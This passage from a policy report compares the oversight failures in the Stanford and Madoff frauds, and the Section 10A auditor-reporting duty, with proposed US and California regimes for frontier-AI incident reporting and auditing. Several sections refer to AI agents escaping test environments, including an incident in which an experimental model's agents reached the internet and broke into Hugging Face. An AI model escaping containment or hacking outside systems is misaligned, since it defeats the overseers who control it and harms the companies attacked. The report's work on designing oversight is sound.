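| December 2002 | SEC examiners | SEC enforcement | Enforcement opened nothing |
| December 2002 | SEC enforcement | Texas State Securities Board | Nobody sent the referral |
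| December 2002 | SEC examiners | Federal Reserve | The Federal Reserve passed the matter to the FBI |
| August 2003 | Texas State Securities Board | SEC enforcement | Enforcement did not follow up |
| October 2003 | NASD | SEC enforcement | Enforcement left it to the examiners |
| April 2005 | SEC examiners | SEC enforcement | Enforcement nearly closed the case, then sought subpoena powers in November |
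| July 2005 | SEC enforcement | NASD | NASD fined the brokerage $10,000 over its advertising |
| April 2008 | SEC | Justice Department | The SEC largely halted its own work until December |

The Texas referral did damage even though it never took place. In late 2002 an accountant in Mexico wrote to the SEC about her mother, who was over 75 and had all her money in Stanford's certificates. She asked how the bank could pay more than 9 percent when Citibank paid 4 percent, and why an unknown Antiguan firm audited it. An examiner drafted a reply but dropped it after hearing that the head of enforcement in Fort Worth had decided to forward her letter to Texas regulators. Nobody forwarded it. When the examiners raised their own findings that month, enforcement staff told them that Texas already had the case.

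The following June, the manager in charge of the examiners concluded that there was "nothing further for us to do", partly because the SEC's enforcement staff had referred the matter to Texas and the Federal Reserve had sent it to the FBI. Two months later, the Texas board sent the SEC a new warning about Stanford. The board's head of enforcement had first telephoned the SEC to discuss it, and he recalled that the official he spoke to never mentioned that Texas was supposed to be handling the case.

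Even a real referral might have achieved little. Texas officials thought the SEC was much better placed to pursue a bank overseas, and the SEC did not share its examination reports with outside agencies, so the board would have received a letter raising concerns without the examiners' findings. That restriction was a policy, not a law, and the SEC could work around it. In 1998 it had given the FBI, customs officers, prosecutors and the tax authorities access to its inquiry files, and in 2005 it set out its examiners' findings in a letter to NASD.

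### Whether the certificates were securities

The SEC and NASD both police the trade in securities, a legal category that covers shares, bonds and many other investments. An ordinary American certificate of deposit is not a security, because bank regulation and deposit insurance already protect the customer. A federal appeals court had treated some Mexican certificates the same way, on the ground that Mexican bank regulation made them almost as safe. Whether Stanford's were securities therefore depended largely on how well Antigua protected depositors. The SEC thought it unlikely that Antigua came close to American standards. Stanford's lawyers disagreed, and the law was unsettled enough for them to have an argument. (American prosecutors later alleged that Stanford had been bribing the head of Antigua's regulator.)

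FINRA's special review (2009) describes how this doubt stopped its own staff. In 2003 an anonymous insider wrote to NASD that Stanford was running a "massive Ponzi scheme". The analyst who handled the letter had learned in training that certificates of deposit were generally not securities. He recorded that NASD had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC. Examiners in NASD's Dallas office who later looked up Stanford would have found "no jurisdiction", but not the letter.

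In July 2005 the SEC sent the problem back to NASD in a five-page letter to its Dallas office. The SEC wrote that the certificates looked "too good to be true" and explained why they were probably securities. The Dallas director was shocked. The SEC could obtain subpoenas and NASD could not, so she did not see how NASD could succeed where the SEC was struggling, but she did not tell the SEC this. The examiner then leading a routine inspection of the brokerage already had suspicions about the certificates. He misread the letter to mean that the SEC was keeping the fraud case and wanted NASD to look only at advertising, so he stopped pursuing the fraud.

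Dallas opened a separate examination in response to the letter and gave the legal question to an examiner who was not a lawyer. Her report relied heavily on Stanford's lawyers for its account of Antiguan regulation and left out the $1.5 billion at stake. A colleague at headquarters then spoke to the general counsel's office by phone for about five minutes, without mentioning that the bank was offshore. The office said that certificates of deposit are not usually securities. NASD could still fine the brokerage for its brochures, because its advertising rules applied regardless of the product.

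The authorities had at least three ways to act without settling the question:

- *The duty of an investment adviser.* Stanford Group was also a registered adviser, and it recommended the certificates while knowing almost nothing about how the bank invested the money. The SEC's examiners had told the firm in 1998 that the ban on deceiving clients applied "without regard to whether a security is involved".
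- *NASD's rule on fair dealing.* Members had to observe "just and equitable principles of trade". NASD had used this rule in cases about insurance premiums and even a broker's misuse of a colleague's credit card.
- *Sales of other investments.* If customers sold shares or bonds to buy certificates, the fraud involved securities after all. The SEC later found about 50 clients who had done so in the last five months of 2008, selling $10.7 million worth.

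So the certificates probably did not fall into a gap, although officials behaved as if they did. It is less certain that any of these routes would have ended the fraud. FINRA says it is impossible to know whether its staff would have found enough evidence. The SEC Office of Inspector General is more confident that a case against the adviser could have stopped its sales and alerted investors. The SEC did not consider such a case in 2005, partly because the new head of enforcement in Fort Worth did not know that the firm was an adviser until the inspector general's staff questioned her in January 2010.

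FINRA's office in Boca Raton, Florida, decided to look at the certificates whether or not they were securities. Dallas had asked it in late 2007 to examine Stanford's Miami branch, but said there were no red flags and did not pass on the SEC's letter. The Florida examiners learned that about 90 percent of the branch's revenue came from the certificates, and that the brokerage would not say how the bank invested. In December 2008 the Dallas director told her Florida counterpart that FINRA had nothing to pursue. He continued, and the next month his staff led surprise examinations of six branches and learned that only Stanford and one colleague knew where most of the money was. FINRA gave its evidence to the SEC, which sued within weeks.

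Florida had some advantages that Dallas lacked in 2005. Former employees were talking, markets had collapsed, and Bernard Madoff had just confessed to an even larger fraud. But the Florida office had asked for the bank's portfolio almost a year before Madoff's arrest.

Madoff's case shows how divided jurisdiction can keep a regulator from seeing half of a company. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. But his fraud was in an advisory business, which he ran from a different floor with separate bank accounts, and FINRA had no power to enforce the law on investment advisers. When he registered that business with the SEC in 2006, the details went into a database that FINRA operated but most of its examiners could not open. FINRA's reviewers wanted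 Congress to extend its powers to advisers. But wider jurisdiction helps only if the authority verifies what firms tell it. The SEC had power over both halves of the firm and missed the fraud too. Its examiners never checked Madoff's claimed trades against independent data, which would probably have exposed him, as SEC (2009) found.

### Who can act on AI in the United States

As of December 2026, the American authorities that have the power to learn about a dangerous model are mostly not the ones that have the power to act on it.

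| Authority | How it learns of an incident | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers must report some incidents; the public may report them | Review reports and pass them on |
| State attorneys general | News, employees, complaints and subpoenas | Sue, and ask a judge for an order |
| The Commerce Department's testing centre | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Evaluate models and advise |
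| Federal officials using export controls | Whatever companies and other agencies tell them | Restrict who may use a model |

New York and Illinois will add their own recipients for incident reports in January. Illinois will send reports to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency, so an office that can sue will see them from the start.

After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general wrote jointly to OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's list of signatories includes Alaska and Florida but none of the three states that have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier AI. The signatories said that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data-privacy statutes, and they relied on "facts already in the public record" (quoted in City & State Pennsylvania, *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*). They asked OpenAI to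 stop the tests and told it to preserve its records on the unreleased model, the discovery of the intrusion and its own reviews. The second demand may prove more useful, since any of the 15 could sue later and would need the evidence.

The Pennsylvania announcement also says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when the company was testing it internally. An official with a proper incident report would have been less likely to make that mistake. The letter is a clear case of overlap, since fifteen offices share a complaint, California has brought its own lawsuit, and no public arrangement establishes who leads.

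A report sent to one of these authorities may not reach the others. California's emergency office can choose to share incident reports, but the law does not clearly allow it to share them with, for example, the Texas attorney general, who also could not get them through a public-records request.

Information from the federal testing centre is at least as hard for a state to get. Some of it may be classified or commercially secret, and a state generally cannot compel a federal agency to hand over its records. If the centre found that a model could escape from its test environment, California's emergency office might never hear of it.

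### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That July, the administration published a plan under which federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the laws it considers cumbersome.

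A reasonable argument for one national rule is that a developer that has an incident in 2027 may have to meet different deadlines in three states, each with its own definition of when the countdown begins. Other states have similar bills pending. CSIS suggests that Congress could base a federal law on what the states have tried.

The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. If it succeeds before a federal reporting duty exists, the overlap in jurisdiction will become a gap. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary, so a developer would not have to report an escaped model to any American authority.

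### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would fill that space, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. A warning would therefore have an obvious federal destination for the first time, and the government could act on it. The proposals differ in what else they would allow:

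- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model that it considered dangerous, but the regulator would have no federal standard to hold a developer to before the danger reached that point.
- *The MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A warning that arrived in time could lead the government to refuse. Approval before release is less obviously useful against a model that the developer never means to release, like the one that did most of the hacking in July.
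- *The SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so some warnings could come from the government's own staff. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would leave stronger state laws in force. A developer could then have to report an incident to California and face a federal order over the same incident, and state and federal officials would still have to settle who investigates.

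### One lead authority or several

The argument for a single lead authority is that it keeps the whole file and cannot close a case by pointing to another agency. Stanford's history offers plenty of evidence for this. FINRA found that none of its own staff ever knew about all the warnings it had received, even though they worked for one organisation. It was even less likely that one person would see the whole pattern across the SEC, NASD, Texas and the Federal Reserve. A lead authority would also have had no reason to rely on the Texas referral.

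But the SEC was the natural leader, and it had the case almost throughout. Handoffs failed most often between two groups in its own Fort Worth office. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that enforcement staff felt pressure to bring large numbers of cases, and the Stanford case would not be quick. Senior officials in Washington also thought Fort Worth was bringing too many Ponzi cases and wanted more accounting fraud cases.

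The office's head of enforcement from 1998 to 2005 took part in six decisions not to pursue Stanford. After he told the examiners in March 2005 that he was not interested, they waited for him to leave the SEC before sending their next referral. He later did some legal work for Stanford, until the SEC's ethics office told him he could not. The inspector general found no improper relationship behind the earlier refusals, but when only one authority has jurisdiction, one official's refusal can be final.

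Supporters of overlap want a second agency because it has different priorities and may take a case that the first one finds unattractive. Some evidence supports them. The SEC probably opened its 1998 inquiry only because the customs service suspected Stanford of money laundering, and FINRA's Florida office went ahead after the Dallas office had given up.

Overlap was useful only when the second authority investigated for itself. Most of the time, though, the extra authorities added very little because they forwarded warnings to the SEC or waited for it, as Wirecard's two supervisors waited for each other. The number of examinations may even have helped Stanford, whose salespeople assured investors that the SEC had given him a "clean bill of health".

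One authority could lead, and remain responsible for a case until another accepted it in writing, while the others kept the power to investigate on their own. This would keep most of both advantages. Such a rule would have exposed the missing Texas referral within weeks. To work in 2005, it would also have had to require each acceptance to state who was investigating what, because NASD acknowledged the SEC's letter in writing and NASD's examiner still thought the SEC had kept the fraud case. The rule would not have made the Fort Worth enforcement staff want the case, so the examiners also needed someone above that office to appeal to.

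A federal body should probably lead on frontier AI, since a model that escapes in California can attack a company anywhere. But no federal body can yet require an incident report, so one given sole authority now would have to rely on what developers chose to tell it. The three bills would give a federal regulator real powers and keep the states as backup enforcers. If Congress passes one of them, it could also require the regulator and the states to record which of them is handling each case.

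## Whether auditors should alert the state

Whichever authority leads on AI will need someone to tell it what is happening inside AI companies. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and employees who speak up risk losing their jobs. An outside auditor can read internal records and, at least in theory, does not depend on the company's managers. But auditors normally owe their clients confidentiality. Unless a law sets out when to break it, an auditor who finds a danger can warn only the company, which may already know about it.

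### Section 10A, step by step

American accountants have had such a law since 1996. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act covers the auditors of companies that file accounts with the SEC. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how a warning moves upwards:

1. The auditor learns that an illegal act has happened or may have happened. It tells the appropriate managers as soon as possible and makes sure that the board of directors, or the board's audit committee, knows.
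2. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior managers have not taken proper and timely action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard report as a result.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor receives no copy in that time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but resigning does not release it from the duty to report.

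The company gets the first chance to fix the problem and then to report it. The law also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports. The SEC's chief accountant receives each report, keeps it confidential and passes it to the enforcement staff. Section 10A does not require the SEC to act on a report, although SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every one.

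### Why auditors file so few reports

By May 2003, more than seven years after the duty began, the SEC had received 29 reports. It had brought actions against eight of the companies, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business or had since corrected the problem. The pace has hardly changed since then, as SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) gives an average of about five reports a year over 29 years.

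That is very few for a duty that covers thousands of companies. In one year around 2002, roughly 140 of the SEC's 600 or so enforcement cases involved accounting or auditing. Auditors may not have noticed an illegal act in every one of those cases, and some acts would have been too small to fall under the duty. Still, the SEC was clearly learning about most accounting problems in other ways.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, explained the low number of reports by saying that managers or directors usually deal with an illegal act in time once an auditor raises it, often with lawyers' help, so the auditor doesn't have to go further. The SEC partly agrees, since it says the duty to report gives auditors "additional leverage" over managers, but it also attributes the low number to a "high reporting threshold". According to GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, SEC officials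 had earlier raised the possibility that auditors sometimes decide no report is required.

Some evidence suggests that auditors have stayed silent when they should have reported. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, or about one for every four reports it received. Six had settled, and in five of those the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years. But nobody counts the cases in which an auditor complained and the board acted, so the AICPA could be right about most cases.

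Of the 29 reports that did arrive, 18 had led to an action or an open investigation, whereas American banks that kept track heard back from the police about a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. These figures measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a narrow duty produces reports worth reading. It also produces very few reports, and some of those never made may have mattered.

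### The company that pays the auditor

An auditor that reports a client will probably lose that client. Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future fees from a developer, and the state would discover a failure to report one time in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million for reporting to be cheaper, and few AI evaluators could pay that. The problem is worse in AI than in accounting because there are so few frontier developers that losing one could cost an evaluator much of its income.

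Facebook paid PwC and Wirecard paid EY for audits that produced clean reports, but this doesn't prove that the fees influenced either firm. Better evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants they audited then cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Emissions are also far easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model.

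The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reduced American auditors' conflict of interest but did not remove it, because companies still pay their own auditors. The act gave board audit committees a larger role, required the partners in charge of audits to rotate, and barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers and assign the auditors itself, which is closer to the Gujarat arrangement. Auditors would then risk much less income by reporting a developer, so even a modest penalty for silence could be enough to make them report. But joining the fee scheme would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out.

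The White House has let the companies decide whether auditors should alert the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would give private bodies a much larger role. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies these bodies would oversee. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies have no democratic authority to decide which risks the public should bear.

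Hadfield and Clark propose separating the two tasks. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those results. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could set rules, monitor the company and penalise it. The government would audit the regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, so Hadfield and Clark expect them to invest in better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

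Competition could also weaken regulation, since companies may prefer the most lenient regulator that still has a licence. The government is supposed to prevent this by measuring results, which is feasible for car accidents or fraudulent payments but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year under a good regulator and a 2 percent chance under a bad one. After five years, the good regulator would have a 95 percent chance of a clean record and the bad one a 90 percent chance, so the government would have almost no basis for taking away the bad one's licence.

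The government could count smaller failures instead, such as agents escaping from test environments. But a private regulator whose licence depended on a low count would have a reason not to look for escapes. The government would need its own skilled staff to check, and a shortage of them was one reason for licensing private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every situation. It seems better suited to AI in hiring or banking, where harms are frequent enough to count, than to preventing the first catastrophe from a frontier model.

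A licence could require private regulators to alert the government to particular dangers. Without this condition, the government might see only the results it chose to measure.

### California's two audit laws and the November recommendations

California has taken up part of this idea. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill sets up a system for recognising *independent verification organisations*, private bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety. They must use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess, says the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

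Audits under the law are voluntary. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that if someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat such an audit as relevant to liability, though not conclusive. This gives developers a reason to seek a favourable audit, but no reason to want an auditor that would alert the state.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who conducts AI audits to register and to meet standards of independence and reporting from 2029. It doesn't require developers to be audited either. As Moses describes the two laws, neither requires auditors to warn the state of a danger.

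One draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have sent the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of that bill. Legislators removed the audit requirement before SB 53 passed.

Newsom reopened the question on 18 September with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verifiers must meet, and gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to advise on four possible changes to the law:

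- placing verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers for periodic audits
- having verifiers check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control.

The fourth change would deal with the reporting gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. None of the four changes covers what a verifier should do if it finds a danger and the company ignores it.

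The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November, and Hadfield was one of the experts who advised on them. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and make them undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). An official would therefore have to know that a model was dangerous and that the company was refusing to act, and an auditor inside the company would be well placed to report both.

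These are proposals. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). The Assure Act, a bill proposed in early December, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026)). Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to an earlier date, so a bill that passes in 2027 might not apply until 2028.

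In Illinois, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's description of the bill that became SB 315. The state's attorney general and emergency agency can obtain the auditor's report. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June, would have required audits twice a year by licensed verifiers. A federal centre would have received and reviewed the results and could have referred problems to the US attorney general.

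| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Who pays? | What must the auditor tell the state, and when? | What must the authority do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | Yes | The company | An illegal act that the board has neither fixed nor reported, one business day after the board's deadline | Nothing specified; the SEC says it investigates |
| Regulatory markets | Yes | The company | Whatever the licence requires | License and audit the private regulators |
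| California, SB 813 | No | Presumably the developer that wants the audit | No duty to warn | Publish criteria for verifiers |
| California, AB 1405 | No | Presumably whoever orders the audit | No duty to warn | Keep a register of auditors |
| California's November recommendations | Yes | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing specified; it could order a shutdown |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer | No separate warning; officials can obtain the yearly report | Nothing specified |
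| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | The developer | The results of each audit | Review the results |

None of the American AI schemes has an equivalent of Section 10A's one-day deadlines. In Illinois, an auditor who discovered an uncontrolled model in February could comply by describing it in a report months later.

### The case for verification by the state

The state could also check developers' claims itself, as Ziosi and colleagues recommend. Companies' disclosures can guide future laws only if they are accurate. The researchers also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before allowing its release, and urge California to strengthen the bodies that could provide that confidence.

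A public verifier does not depend on the developer for fees and can pass a finding to an enforcement agency without breaking a client's confidence, but it may depend on politicians. In November, staff at the federal testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The administration wants American AI companies to succeed, so a tester who answers to it may also feel pressure to find nothing wrong.

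The state also has no separate supply of experts to hire. One contributor to the report by Ziosi and colleagues now works at California's emergency office, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an examiner may be checking a past or future employer.

Private auditors could do most of the examination, and state staff could repeat a random sample of it, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would need fewer officials than having the state audit every developer, and an auditor that overlooked something would run a real risk of embarrassment.

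### The case against compulsory and embedded auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They wrote that it had no common procedures and no rules of professional conduct under which an auditor could face consequences for bad work. If lawmakers require audits before these exist, companies may buy certificates that mean little.

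This is a good argument for setting standards first, but a weaker one against ever requiring audits, because requiring them would help create the auditing profession. Some developers have also abandoned it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic said in 2024 that it was too early to know what standards an audit should apply, but by June 2026 it wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders.

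AI models are also harder to audit than accounts. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, lists the difficulty of auditing general-purpose technology among the problems California faces, along with conflicts of interest. An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed rules, while an AI auditor often has only the developer's own framework, which may be vague. The standards California is considering would help if they are specific enough for an auditor to tell when a developer has failed to meet them.

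Auditors embedded inside a company would see events as they happened, but they might befriend employees and come to share their view of what is normal. Each auditor with access to a model's weights is also another person a thief could target. Rotating auditors and limiting their access would reduce these risks, but the auditors would then know the company less well.

A duty to alert the state could also make employees less candid. Under a compulsory scheme, a developer could not dismiss the auditor, but its engineers could stop mentioning their doubts. Section 10A limits this effect by giving the company time to respond first. That delay is tolerable when a company has misstated its inventory, but much less so when a model has escaped.

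### What duty an AI auditor would need

Suppose OpenAI had an embedded auditor in July 2026 with a duty modelled on Section 10A, and that an escaped agent counted as an illegal act. When OpenAI's staff discovered the compromised package service on 5 July and fixed the flaws they knew about, the auditor would probably have concluded that management had acted properly, and so would not have alerted the state.

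Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again on 8 July. If the auditor had noticed that day and gone straight to the board, the board's deadline would have been 9 July and the auditor's 10 July, the day before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. This best case allows managers no time to respond and assumes that the auditor saw something OpenAI's own staff apparently missed.

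How an AI auditor must report a problem should therefore depend on its urgency. If an auditor learns that an agent has reached an outside network without permission or taken administrator credentials, the auditor should tell the state and the board at the same time, without having to judge whether the company's response is adequate. For less urgent problems, such as a developer skipping a risk assessment its framework requires, the steps of Section 10A would work well, because the company could correct the mistake before anyone outside heard about it.

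The auditor would also need protection from lawsuits, and the penalty for staying silent would need to be large enough to matter but not so large that the auditor reported every oddity. Another useful accounting rule requires American companies to tell the SEC within four business days when their auditor resigns or is dismissed, and to disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in its 2002 fiscal year and reviewed them all, partly to find cases in which an auditor should have filed a Section 10A report. AI developers could be required to make similar disclosures when they dismiss a safety auditor.

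The authority should also have a duty to respond. It could be required to acknowledge an auditor's warning within a day, question the developer within a few more, and record why it acted or did not. There are so few frontier developers that the number of warnings should be manageable, though an agency that received thousands of reports could not promise this. The auditor would need direct access to the developer's security logs, since otherwise it would learn of an escape only when the company's own staff noticed one.
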